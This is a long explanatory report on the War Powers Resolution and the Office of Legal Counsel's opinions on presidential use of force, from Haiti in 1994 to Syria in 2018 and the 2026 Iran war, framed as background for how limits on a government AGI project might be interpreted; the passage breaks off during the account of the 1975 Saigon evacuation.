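# Executive Branch Legal Opinions on the War Powers Resolution, and Who Would Interpret Limits on a Government AGI Project

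## The War Powers Resolution and the office that interprets it

The *War Powers Resolution* is a United States statute that limits how long a president may keep armed forces in fighting that Congress has not authorized. Congress enacted it over President Richard Nixon's veto on November 7, 1973, in the last years of the Vietnam War. Its best-known provision sets the limit at 60 days. Government lawyers have done far more than judges to interpret that provision, especially lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose legal opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Lawyers in the same position would be the first to interpret any statute that limited a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

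The Constitution splits the power to make war between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise, fund and make rules for the armed forces. It also lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's constitutional powers. Article II makes the president commander in chief. Neither article settles who decides whether to launch a rescue raid or a week of airstrikes.

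That gap became a crisis during the Vietnam War. Congress had authorized force there in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, but President Lyndon Johnson maintained that he could have fought without it. Congress repealed the resolution in 1971, and President Richard Nixon kept bombing while he withdrew troops. The Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 8* (2024) recounts that Congress then cut off money for operations in Southeast Asia and was still in dispute with the White House over Cambodia in 1973, the year it passed the War Powers Resolution.

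### What the statute requires

Section 2(c) allows a president to send forces into hostilities in only three situations: Congress has declared war, Congress has passed a law that specifically authorizes the operation, or an attack on the country, its territories or its military has caused a national emergency. If binding, this would rule out much of what presidents have done on their own authority, but executive branch lawyers have never accepted it as binding. In its *Overview of the War Powers Resolution* (1984), a memo for the attorney general, OLC recounted that within weeks of enactment the State Department dismissed 2(c) as a "declaratory statement of policy." In 1975 the department's legal adviser listed six further situations in which a president could act alone, including rescuing Americans and protecting embassies, and added that the list was not complete. The drafting history gives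 this view some support. By OLC's account, the House and Senate disagreed in 1973 over whether 2(c) should be binding, and the Senate accepted the House's position that it should be only a statement of policy.

Section 4(a) deals with reports. When there is no declaration of war, the president must report to Congress in writing within 48 hours of introducing forces

1. into hostilities, or into situations where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities;
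2. into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters while equipped for combat, unless the deployment is only for supply, replacement, repair or training;
3. in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

The report must give the circumstances of the deployment, the legal authority for it, and its estimated scope and duration. Only a report under section 4(a)(1), which covers hostilities, starts the 60-day period.

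Much therefore depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) cites the House report on the original bill, which extended the term to confrontations in which nobody had fired yet but armed conflict was a clear and present danger. Administrations since Gerald Ford's have preferred a narrower definition centered on exchanges of fire.

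Presidents also avoid specifying which paragraph they are reporting under, and usually describe their letters only as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 168 reports from 1975 through March 2017, only one of which cited section 4(a)(1). Ford submitted that report, on the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship seized off Cambodia, after the operation was over and the forces had left the area. OLC wrote in 1984 that administrations thought it important not to be forced to classify a deployment. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology* explains that the New York University researchers who built a database of the reports often had to infer the relevant paragraph from the wording of the letter.

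At least on paper, vagueness does not stop the 60-day clock. Under section 5(b), the president must end the use of force within 60 calendar days after a hostilities report "is submitted or is required to be submitted", whichever comes first. This deadline does not apply if Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, extended the period by law, or become physically unable to meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying to Congress in writing that the safety of the forces makes their continued use unavoidable during their withdrawal.

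Suppose a president orders airstrikes on day 0 and Congress never votes on them. The 48-hour report is due on day 2. If he files it that day, he must end the strikes by day 62. Section 5(b) lets him continue until day 92 if he makes the certification, but only in the course of a prompt withdrawal. Reporting early moves the limit forward, to day 60 if he reports on day 0. Reporting late or not at all doesn't extend it, because the 60 days still run from day 2, when the report was due. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, dates the first strikes of the 2026 Iran war to February 28 and the report to March 2, which put the limit at May 1, day 62.

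If Congress does nothing, the authority to continue an operation runs out after 60 days, so Congress does not have to vote to stop it. A president who wants more time has to ask Congress for it. Section 6 provides expedited procedures for that request, which let Congress authorize the operation within the 60 days.

Section 5(c), by contrast, requires Congress to act. At any time during unauthorized hostilities abroad, Congress can pass a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove the forces. Both houses pass a concurrent resolution, but it does not go to the president for signature or veto. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a different statute, that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. OLC has since described 5(c) as unconstitutional. Most lawyers agree, according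 to Anderson (2026) in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, though some scholars doubt that *Chadha* applies to 5(c), and no court has ruled on the question. Congress responded to *Chadha* in 1983 by giving joint resolutions a fast track in the Senate. Joint resolutions have the force of law, but the president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

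On June 23, 2026, both houses agreed to a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) for the first time. *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) directed the president to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, with an exception for defense against imminent attack. The Senate vote was 50 to 48 (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*). The war continued, and in November Zengerle (2026) wrote in *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* that President Donald Trump insisted both that he had won it and that it would go on.

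Section 8 sets rules for interpreting the statute, two of which matter later in this report. During the Vietnam War, some courts held that Congress had authorized the war by funding it and extending the draft. Section 8(a)(1) is meant to prevent that inference. It bars anyone from inferring authority for hostilities from any law, including an appropriation, unless the law specifically authorizes them and states that it is intended as authorization under the War Powers Resolution. If Congress funds munitions on day 40 of the hypothetical air campaign, the limit stays at day 62 unless the bill also includes that authorization and statement.

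Under section 8(d), nothing in the War Powers Resolution is intended to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or the president, and nothing in it grants the president any authority to use force that he would otherwise lack. This provision and section 2(c) make it hard to defend the common reading that the resolution lets every president wage war for 60 days without Congress's approval. Scott Anderson gave a description closer to the text on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal affairs site. He said the statute neither bars a president from using force on his own authority nor endorses it, but puts a time limit on it if he does.

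### May he start, and must he stop?

Public argument about war powers constantly confuses two legal questions. The constitutional question is whether the president may start using force without Congress, and the statutory question is whether he must stop after 60 days. An operation that was lawful on day 0 can be unlawful on day 63. It can also be unlawful from the first strike, in which case its legality doesn't depend on how long it lasts. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, took that view of the Iran war at a session summarized in Brookings's *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026). She argued that the date that mattered was February 28, when the president should have gone to Congress, and that the 60-day limit was a backstop for his failure to do so. A lawsuit filed that September by NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, also rests on the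 constitutional question. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the suit asks a federal judge to declare the war illegal under the clause that gives Congress the power to declare war.

OLC's best-known arguments also concern starting military operations. OLC argues from historical practice that presidents have used force for so long without effective objection from Congress that the practice shows what the Constitution permits. It attaches two conditions. The president must reasonably find that the operation serves an important national interest, and the operation's expected nature, scope and duration must fall short of what OLC calls war in the constitutional sense, a conflict so large that only Congress may begin it. A president who meets both conditions can still face the limit on day 62.

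The arguments about the meaning of "hostilities" concern when a president must stop military action. One argument is that one-sided strikes, with little danger to American forces, do not count as hostilities. The Obama administration relied on a version of it over Libya in 2011, and the Trump administration used it again for the 2025 strikes on boats that it linked to drug cartels. Another argument is that hostilities can be intermittent, so a pause ends one set of hostilities and any later fighting starts a new 60-day period. The Trump administration made this argument about Iran.

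Nixon's objection to the statute is harder to classify because it answers the statutory question with a constitutional argument. He argued that the president need not stop on day 62 because Congress had no power to make him. OLC took the opposite view in a 1980 opinion, concluding that Congress could impose the limit. OLC's critics think it has been wrong about both when a president may start military action and when he must stop.

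Courts have not enforced the 60-day limit. They have dismissed the suits seeking enforcement before ruling on the merits, so the executive branch's interpretation usually stands.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

Federal law makes the attorney general the legal adviser to the president and the executive departments, and the attorney general has delegated much of that work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which does not serve as counsel to Congress. The president appoints the head of the office, an assistant attorney general, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss that person at will. An acting head sometimes runs the office. According to OLC, requests for opinions come from the White House counsel, the agencies and other parts of the Justice Department, typically on especially difficult questions or ones on which two agencies disagree.

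The office's guidance to its own lawyers, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), describes their advice as "controlling." It is less clear what makes it so. *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), a sworn statement by a career OLC official, attributes it to "custom and practice," since agencies traditionally follow OLC's advice on what they may lawfully do. A federal district court went further in a decision available on FindLaw, observing that OLC appears to concede that its formal written opinions are legally binding. For agencies whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, OLC will normally issue an opinion only after the agency has promised in writing to follow it.

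Officials also have a personal reason to follow OLC opinions. The watchdog group CREW (2017) argued in a brief against the Justice Department that federal employees who rely on an OLC opinion are immune from prosecution. This is a litigant's broad claim, but an officer who has been told in writing that a strike is lawful is safer from prosecution than one who has been told it is unlawful.

Within the executive branch, only the president and the attorney general can overrule OLC. Until one of them does, an OLC opinion stands as the government's position. It tends to outlast the administration that asked for it because OLC gives great weight to its past opinions.

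The 2010 guidance requires OLC's lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, not merely a defense of what the administration wants, even when the law hinders the administration's aims. It also makes the office responsible for helping the president achieve his objectives within the law, a responsibility that courts do not have. This difference matters most where judges are unlikely to step in, and OLC acknowledges that its advice there "may effectively be the final word".

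Outsiders can read only some of that advice. OLC presumes that it should publish its significant opinions promptly, and considers this especially important when it has concluded that a statute is unconstitutional and the government is acting on that conclusion. After consulting the agency that requested an opinion, an internal committee decides whether to publish it. Watzel describes publication as discretionary. OLC withholds opinions that would reveal classified information, privileged advice or internal deliberations, and it gives much of its advice orally or by email. On January 13, 2026, OLC posted an opinion it had written three weeks earlier on a military operation in Venezuela. Its September 5, 2025, memo on lethal strikes against drug cartels remained entirely secret, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights were suing to get it.

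## The case that presidents may use force short of war without Congress

The Constitution does not specify which uses of force amount to a war that only Congress can declare, and the Supreme Court has rarely offered guidance. OLC's lawyers therefore look to what presidents have done over two centuries and how Congress has responded.

### The historical practice argument

William Rehnquist, the future chief justice, set out an early version of the argument in *The President and the War Power* (1970), when he headed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) under Nixon. He wrote it to defend Nixon's decision to send American troops from South Vietnam into Cambodia. Rehnquist began with the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where the delegates replaced "make" with "declare" in a draft that let Congress "make war." James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed the change so that the president could repel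 sudden attacks. In Rehnquist's view, it was clear that the framers meant to divide the war power but did not try to fix the exact boundary.

Rehnquist also denied that all fighting between nations is war. In *Bas v. Tingy*, an 1800 case about an undeclared naval conflict with France, the Supreme Court distinguished a war between whole nations from an "imperfect" war confined to certain places, persons and things. The distinction gives only limited support to a president acting without Congress, because Congress had authorized the fighting with France. Rehnquist acknowledged that it did not settle who may start a limited conflict.

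Rehnquist relied on past practice. Thomas Jefferson sent warships to the Mediterranean in 1801 to protect American shipping from Tripoli, though he told Congress that they would need its approval to go on the offensive. James Polk marched an army into territory claimed by Mexico before Congress declared war in 1846. William McKinley sent 5,000 troops to China in 1900, Woodrow Wilson occupied the Mexican port of Veracruz for seven months in 1914, and Harry Truman went to war in Korea in 1950, all, according to Rehnquist, without prior authorization. Congress ratified some presidential actions afterward, acquiesced in others and sometimes did nothing while individual members protested.

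Rehnquist wrote that a long practice in which Congress acquiesces is "some evidence" that the Constitution permits it, but that conduct Congress had no effective chance to oppose cannot settle the matter as a court ruling would. His main argument for the Cambodia operation was that Congress had sanctioned the Vietnam conflict in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, and that crossing the border was a tactical decision for the commander in chief. The operation therefore did not depend on the argument from past practice.

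Rehnquist's successors made stronger claims based on the same history. Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel in Trump's first term, made the fullest case in *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018). He argued that practice has to settle the scope of the president's war powers because courts have said almost nothing about it, and that the Supreme Court gives practice great weight in disputes between the president and Congress. He wrote that this history "points strongly in one direction," and cited one scholar's finding that 124 of 141 deployments between 1798 and 1956 went ahead without Congress's prior approval. He added that presidents had sent Congress more than eighty reports of hostilities since 1973 that relied on no statute.

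In a count of this kind, a landing in Honolulu during an 1874 riot, one of OLC's own examples, has the same weight as the Korean War. But OLC's lawyers do not think the history lets presidents start any war they like. Rehnquist accepted that a president must go to Congress once hostilities "reach a certain scale," and Engel quoted the line with approval. OLC therefore needed a way to tell when an operation is too large to undertake without Congress, and it developed one for Haiti.

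### Haiti, 1994

In September 1994 President Bill Clinton was preparing to invade Haiti to restore its elected government, which military leaders had overthrown. Those leaders agreed to give up power on September 18, after learning that American paratroopers had begun loading for the invasion, and US troops landed the next day without a fight. On September 27 Walter Dellinger, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), gave the legal justification in *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994), a letter to four senators who had asked for it. He defended both the planned invasion, with up to 20,000 troops, and the peaceful landing.

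Clinton had set no end date. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's database, he told Congress that UN peacekeepers would replace the American-led coalition "after a period of months." He also reported that the peacekeepers would leave after a new Haitian government took office in early 1996.

Dellinger relied on three grounds in combination, one of which was a 1993 appropriations act. The act expressed Congress's nonbinding view that the president should not spend money on military operations in Haiti without congressional approval, unless he reported in advance that the deployment served national security and that he had clear objectives, an exit strategy and a cost estimate, among other things. Three of the four senators Dellinger was writing to had sponsored this provision. Clinton (1994), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Deployment of United States Armed Forces*, made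 the required findings on September 18 and listed the restoration of democratic government first among the American interests at stake. Dellinger applied Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 framework, under which a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he defies it. He concluded that Congress had either implicitly authorized the Haiti deployment or at least invited the president to act on his own responsibility.

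He also argued that the deployment satisfied the War Powers Resolution, because a statute that regulates deployments into hostilities presupposes that presidents can order them. He did not say whether the 60-day limit was constitutional, and noted in a footnote that the Clinton administration had not yet had to face that question.

Finally, Dellinger argued that the operation was not a war in the constitutional sense, and introduced the nature, scope and duration test. He wrote that a president deciding whether he needed Congress's approval could consider how large, long and dangerous he expected the operation to be. The most important risk was that US forces would meet significant armed resistance or "suffer or inflict substantial casualties." Dellinger thought the operation fell short of war partly because Haiti's legitimate government had consented, Clinton hoped that the military leaders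 would step down before any shooting, and the plan included no preparatory bombardment. He did not treat the number of troops as decisive, because Clinton was sending so many to deter resistance.

Dellinger cited precedents for deployments at a government's invitation, including William Howard Taft's landing of marines in Nicaragua and Franklin Roosevelt's occupation of Greenland and Iceland before the United States entered the Second World War. He added that a deployment can be a war even when the government has invited it. The letter was a fairly narrow precedent because it covered an operation that Congress had conditionally accepted, the recognized government wanted, and the president expected to involve little or no fighting.

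### Bosnia, 1995

A year later, Clinton planned to send 20,000 ground troops to Bosnia to help NATO enforce a new peace agreement. Allies and other countries, including Russia, would provide about twice that number. Dellinger approved the plan on November 30 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995), a memo for the White House counsel. He described a limited mission to ensure stability while the agreement took effect, but did not specify how many months it would last. He conceded that combat was possible but thought extensive or sustained fighting unlikely. He cited national interests in peace in Europe and in the credibility of NATO and the United Nations.

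Dellinger was more worried about using ground troops in Bosnia than he had been in Haiti. He called their use "an essentially different, and more problematic, type of intervention" than the earlier U.S. air and naval operations in the region. Ground troops are more likely to kill and be killed, and they are harder to withdraw once fighting starts. If they become trapped in a growing conflict, Congress may have to vote on a war that it can no longer realistically refuse. For that reason, Dellinger wrote, there was arguably a greater need for Congress to approve such a deployment at the outset.

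Dellinger nevertheless concluded that Clinton could act without Congress's approval. The warring parties had reached the agreement themselves, were largely observing an earlier ceasefire, and had invited the NATO force and guaranteed its safety. The allies had also agreed to withdraw if compliance broke down completely. His conclusion therefore depended on a prediction that the peace would hold well enough for the troops to be able to leave.

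For Bosnia, Dellinger could not reuse his first ground from Haiti, that Congress had accepted the deployment on conditions. Congress had instead expressed the view in a 1994 appropriations act that none of the act's money should pay for sending troops to take part in a Bosnian peace settlement. Dellinger mentioned this in a footnote and did not return to Jackson's framework. The provision was not binding, and Congress never turned it into a prohibition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia Implementation Force (IFOR) and Stabilization Force (SFOR)*, the House narrowly defeated a bill to bar funds for the troops, and neither chamber passed a measure endorsing Clinton's policy. Bosnia became a precedent for acting without even the qualified support that Congress had given over Haiti.

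### Libya, 2011

Unlike the deployments to Haiti and Bosnia, where officials hoped for little or no fighting, the Libya operation began with an attack. In March 2011 Muammar Qadhafi's forces were preparing to retake the rebel-held city of Benghazi, and he promised to show "no mercy." The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians on March 17, and the United States and its partners launched airstrikes two days later. On April 1, Caroline Krass, principal deputy at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), explained the office's earlier advice in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011). President Barack Obama had ruled out ground troops, except possibly for search and rescue, and the risk of substantial American casualties was low. Obama gave no end date but promised a rapid handover, and by March 31 NATO had taken charge of the coalition's operations.

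Krass organized the earlier opinions into OLC's two-part test, with one question about the national interest and one about whether the operation would be a war in the constitutional sense.

The national-interest test drew on older opinions. In an opinion on Somalia, the Office of Legal Counsel (1992) accepted a president's power to protect "important national interests" and counted the credibility of the Security Council among them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Deployment of United States Armed Forces to Haiti* (2004) added regional stability to those interests. In both cases, American citizens were also in danger. Krass relied only on regional stability and the Security Council's credibility, and wrote that a president may use force even when not repelling an attack on the United States.

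On the second question, Krass set a higher threshold than Dellinger had. She wrote that generally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" amount to war, typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. Dellinger had considered the casualties US forces might inflict as well as those they might suffer. Krass quoted his language when she described the Haiti letter, but she included only the danger to Americans in her own threshold, so an air campaign can do enormous damage to a weak opponent and stay below it.

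Krass also chose precedents that gave Obama wide latitude. NATO had bombed targets in Bosnia for 17 days in 1995 and in Yugoslavia for about two months in 1999, and neither the president nor OLC had treated those campaigns as wars that needed Congress's prior approval. Krass acknowledged that the risk of sustained conflict in Libya might not be "negligible," the word Dellinger had used about Haiti, but she thought the absence of ground troops and the limited aims made up for that risk. The fighting continued after her opinion, and by June the administration was in a separate dispute over whether the 60-day limit applied.

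### The Islamic State, 2014

Karl Thompson, then OLC's principal deputy, applied the two questions to a different kind of enemy in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Targeted Airstrikes Against the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant* (2014). The memo is dated December 30 and records advice that OLC gave before the strikes began on August 8. It covers strikes at five places in Iraq:

- near Erbil, where American diplomats and military advisers were based;
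- at Mount Sinjar, where Islamic State fighters were besieging thousands of Yezidis, members of a religious minority;
- at the Mosul Dam, which Iraqi forces were trying to recapture and whose collapse could have flooded cities as far away as Baghdad;
- at Amirli, a besieged town of Shiite Turkmen where aircraft were dropping food and water;
- at the Haditha Dam, which Iraqi forces were defending.

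Obama ruled out sending combat troops back to Iraq but declined to give a timetable for the strikes.

Thompson relied on three interests: protecting Americans, helping Iraq at its request, and preventing atrocities. For Mount Sinjar and Amirli, he relied on Iraq's request and the threat to civilians, and did not claim that Americans were in danger there. Earlier OLC opinions had often mentioned humanitarian aims but given more weight to other interests. Thompson made humanitarian protection part of the legal basis, but only in combination with one of the other two interests.

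He also acknowledged that the two-part test was "a recent refinement." He explained that in earlier opinions OLC had often asked only whether an operation served the national interest or only whether it was a war, even if those opinions addressed many of the same considerations. The test is thus much newer than the precedents behind it, and most of the presidents who set those precedents were never asked whether they met the test.

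How a lawyer defines an operation also affects how large it looks. Obama sent Congress four separate reports on these strikes, each describing a limited mission, and Thompson treated each mission as having its own narrow objective. On September 10, two days after the last report, Obama announced a "systematic campaign of airstrikes" against the group. Thompson did not analyze the wider campaign, so he did not have to decide whether the whole campaign was a war in the constitutional sense. The White House had not asked him about it, and by then the administration was relying on statutes passed in 2001 and 2002.

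### Syria, 2018

Engel's Syria opinion, dated May 31, 2018, concerns a much smaller operation. On April 13, six days after the Syrian government used chemical weapons in a suburb of Damascus, the United States, with Britain and France, launched 105 missiles at three facilities linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. The missiles landed within minutes of one another, and the operation lasted several hours. No American aircraft entered Syrian airspace.

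Trump cited regional stability, Syria's humanitarian crisis, and the need to deter the use and spread of chemical weapons. Engel knew of no earlier president who had relied on the last of these to justify force under domestic law, but he considered it consistent with interests that OLC had accepted before. He also deferred heavily to the president on which interests are important. He considered that question "more of policy than of law" and saw OLC's task as setting out the president's reasons and fitting them into its precedents. Read this way, the national-interest test excludes very little, and the definition of war is the main limit on the president.

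Engel applied that part of the test more strictly than his predecessors in one respect, because he also considered whether Syria, Russia or Iran might respond to the missile strikes and start a larger conflict. Officials advised him that this was unlikely. They had chosen targets tied to the chemical weapons program, timed the strikes for about 4 a.m. to reduce deaths, and used an existing channel to avoid clashes with Russian forces. By this reasoning, even a brief strike on a powerful country could require Congress's approval if it seemed likely to lead to a war. But OLC cannot make such predictions itself and has to rely on the administration's own intelligence and military officials.

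Engel applied the same test in the Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020), which addressed the drone strike that killed the Iranian general in Baghdad. He accepted officials' advice that the strike was unlikely to lead to full-scale war, and he cited the 2002 Iraq authorization as a second legal basis. The public did not see a redacted copy of the opinion until July 2021, according to Anderson's *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike* (2021).

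OLC has sometimes claimed far more power for the president. In 2001, it concluded that Congress's power to declare war does not constrain the president's "plenary" authority to respond to terrorist threats with force (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Its 2002 opinion on Iraq was similarly expansive. The two-part test is moderate by comparison, since it leaves at least the largest conflicts to Congress.

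### The five operations compared

The operations differ in almost every respect except that officials expected American losses to be limited.

| Operation | Ground troops | Preliminary bombing | UN or allied mandate | Expected casualties | Aim of changing a regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Up to 20,000 | No | UN resolution; consent of the recognized government | No serious casualties on either side | Yes, by removing military rulers |
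| Bosnia, 1995 | About 20,000 | No, though NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces earlier that year | NATO force with UN support; invitation from the warring parties | Some risk of suffering and inflicting casualties | No |
| Libya, 2011 | None, except possibly for search and rescue | Airstrikes were the operation itself | UN resolution authorizing force; coalition, then NATO | Low for US forces | No, not as a military aim |
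| Islamic State, 2014 | No combat troops | Airstrikes were the operation itself | No UN authorization of force; Iraq's request | Limited, given the absence of ground combat | No |
| Syria, 2018 | None | Missile strikes were the operation itself | No UN authorization of force; joint action with Britain and France | Low for US forces, with efforts to limit Syrian deaths | No |

The weight of a factor can change from one opinion to the next, as it did with bombing. Dellinger counted the absence of a preparatory bombardment as a reason why the Haiti operation was not a war. The Libya operation consisted largely of bombing, so Krass narrowed the point, arguing that the important fact was that no ground invasion would follow.

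Executive branch opinions first cited UN authorization as a reason for using force, then justified force without it. Krass treated the Security Council's credibility as one of only two national interests in Libya, while noting that domestic law does not require a UN resolution. Three years later, the Council had not authorized force in Iraq, and Thompson instead cited its general appeal for international help. For Syria, Engel cited resolutions that condemned chemical weapons but did not authorize the strikes.

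The opinions are hardest to reconcile on regime change. Clinton planned to remove Haiti's government, by force if necessary, and Dellinger did not think this made the operation a war. Yet in the Bosnia opinion, he counted it in Clinton's favor that the new operation did not aim to change a regime "as did the planned Haitian intervention." Krass, Thompson and Engel all gave similar weight to the absence of that aim. Thompson also cited Haiti to show that sending even 20,000 troops to oust dictators need not amount to war. A lawyer could therefore use these precedents to argue for or against the president's authority to remove a foreign leader by force without Congress, as OLC's lawyers would have known when they considered Venezuela in December 2025.

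A defender of the test would answer that lawyers normally weigh several factors this way. Krass wrote that the inquiry "turns on no single factor," so an operation can lack one reassuring feature and still have enough others. OLC also did not approve steadily larger operations, since the Syrian strikes were much smaller than the deployments to Haiti and Bosnia. It changed which reasons a president could give and which conditions he could do without. By 2018, OLC no longer required Congress's qualified support, the target government's consent, a UN mandate or a threat to American lives.

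### Why OLC prefers a flexible test

The first practical argument for the test is speed. Rehnquist wrote in 1970 that the framers recognized the need for a quick response to rapidly developing events abroad. Krass made the same argument in 2011, adding that a crisis may leave Congress no time to deliberate. Her best example is Benghazi, since Qadhafi announced on March 17 that his assault would begin that night, and a president who waited for hearings and votes in both houses might have acted too late. The siege of Mount Sinjar, where people were trapped without enough food or water, was also an emergency.

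The other operations fit this argument less well. Congress had set out its conditions for Haiti almost a year before the landing. Clinton was planning the Bosnia deployment while the parties were still negotiating, and Trump waited six days before striking Syria. In each case, Congress could at least have begun debating. A president's need for some power to act first in an emergency does not explain why he should have the same power when there is time to ask Congress.

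Haiti suggests a different reason, which is that a threat to invade is more credible if the president can carry it out without a vote. The military leaders there gave in only after they learned that the invasion was under way. Dellinger relied on this reason when he interpreted the War Powers Resolution. He wrote that Congress's main purpose was to prevent another Vietnam or Korea, and that it had not meant to stop presidents from using or threatening force for important diplomatic goals when there was little risk of sustained conflict.

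A flexible test also avoids some odd results of a fixed rule. If the law required Congress's approval for any deployment of more than 5,000 troops, it would cover a peacekeeping force that every party had invited but not a missile strike that might provoke Russia. OLC's test considers both size and danger, but it relies on what the president expects at the start. An operation that grows far beyond that forecast may have been lawful when it began, and OLC's five opinions offer no clear rule for when the president must then go to Congress.

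### What the reporting rules presuppose

OLC's lawyers find support for this view in the War Powers Resolution itself. Dellinger argued in 1994 that its structure, which requires a report within 48 hours and then sets a 60-day limit, "makes sense only if" the president may sometimes send forces into hostilities without prior authorization. If every such deployment were already illegal, Congress would have had little reason to set a deadline for ending it.

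Because of section 8(d), OLC does not make the stronger claim that Congress authorized the president to use force for 60 days. It argues that Congress recognized a power the president already had under the Constitution, and that section 8(d) left this power unchanged.

Krass took the argument further, writing that by letting hostilities continue for 60 or 90 days, Congress signaled that its approval mattered most for major, prolonged conflicts and less for limited ones. This inference is weaker than Dellinger's. The deadline suggests that Congress expected presidents to use force on their own in some circumstances, but it does not show which ones. They might include airstrikes to protect foreign civilians, or only rescues and responses to attacks. Critics of OLC favor the narrower reading, based on text and history.

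Inferring presidential power from the 60-day limit also makes it harder for executive branch lawyers to dismiss the limit itself. Dellinger accepted that Congress may regulate the president's use of the armed forces "within constitutional limits," and Krass described the president's independent power as existing "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it." Both left room for a statute requiring a president to stop using force.

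## The case that the 60-day limit is valid but narrow

In 1980, OLC concluded that the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit is constitutional. Most administrations since then have not disputed that conclusion. When a president wanted to keep fighting past the limit, his lawyers argued that it did not apply to the operation, usually based on their reading of "hostilities" or "introduced."

### The February 1980 opinion

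In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. While officials were considering a rescue, the attorney general asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) how the War Powers Resolution affected the president's power to use force without Congress. John Harmon, the head of OLC, answered on February 12 in *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980). He thought the president could order three kinds of operation on his own authority: keeping forces, such as the fleet in the Persian Gulf, where they ran some risk of a fight; sending an expedition to rescue the hostages, or to retaliate if Iran harmed them; and repelling an assault that threatened vital American interests in the region.

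That part of the opinion relies on the historical practice argument, but Harmon also saw a limit in that history. He wrote that presidents had sent troops to Korea and Vietnam without prior authorization, but that the troops had stayed only with the approval of Congress, which has to provide the money. On this view, a president may act first but needs Congress's approval to continue a war.

Harmon defended the 60-day limit in a single paragraph. The president can extend it by up to 30 days for "unavoidable military necessity", and Harmon thought this enough to preserve the president's role as commander in chief "under any scenarios we can hypothesize." In practice, the limit puts the burden on the president to convince Congress that the fighting should continue. Harmon could not say that this burden intruded unconstitutionally on executive power. He added that Congress may regulate by statute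 how a president uses his inherent powers.

The argument is brief, given how much others have relied on it. The extra 30 days are only for withdrawing forces, so they don't help a president who believes that stopping on day 62 would lose the war. Harmon did not discuss this situation, but he would presumably have answered that the president had already had two months to persuade Congress.

Harmon, writing three years before *Chadha*, rejected withdrawal by concurrent resolution under section 5(c) because such a resolution never goes to the president. The same objection applies to the 2026 concurrent resolution on Iran. The 60-day limit was an ordinary law, passed over Nixon's veto, and Harmon thought Congress could end hostilities by passing another such law.

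Harmon upheld the limit but read the rest of the statute narrowly. He thought a president could satisfy the duty to consult Congress by talking to a select group of its leaders. He excluded sporadic attacks on American forces already abroad from the reporting rules, because such attacks do not generally involve the "full military engagements" that were Congress's main concern. He thought the rules also would not ordinarily cover American troops in a country that was fighting guerrillas, unless the troops had orders to command, coordinate or accompany the local forces in operations.

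Harmon also excluded military personnel working under the CIA, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) later reversed him. In October 1983, its lawyers reread the Senate debate he had cited and found no remark supporting his account of it, because the senators had been arguing about civilians. In the same period, the State Department proposed that only deployments into hostilities required follow-up reports every six months. According to OLC's 1984 overview, the office disagreed, mainly because the text covered all reported deployments, but also because the rule would have forced the administration to classify deployments by whether they were into hostilities.

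Harmon's conclusion about the 60-day limit has lasted better than his view of the CIA. The journalist Charlie Savage, in *Republicans and the Myth that Every President Since Nixon ...* (2015), pointed out that no later administration had revoked it and that no president after Nixon had formally declared the limit void. Some of their lawyers thought it was void, including C. Boyden Gray, George H. W. Bush's White House counsel. In a 1990 memo, Gray explained that the question rarely had to be settled because no president had wanted to risk losing congressional support by defying the resolution, so executive branch lawyers often had to find a theory under which the limit had not been triggered.

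### Scalia and the evacuation of Saigon

The earliest of these readings concerns how the use of force begins. In April 1975 North Vietnamese forces were closing in on Saigon, and President Ford wanted to use troops to evacuate Americans and foreigners endangered by their association with Americans. On April 10 Rod Hills, a White House lawyer, gave the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) an hour to tell him what legal restrictions applied. Antonin Scalia, who headed OLC and later became a Supreme Court justice, recorded the advice two days later in OLC's *Use of Troops in Vietnam and Cambodia* (1975).

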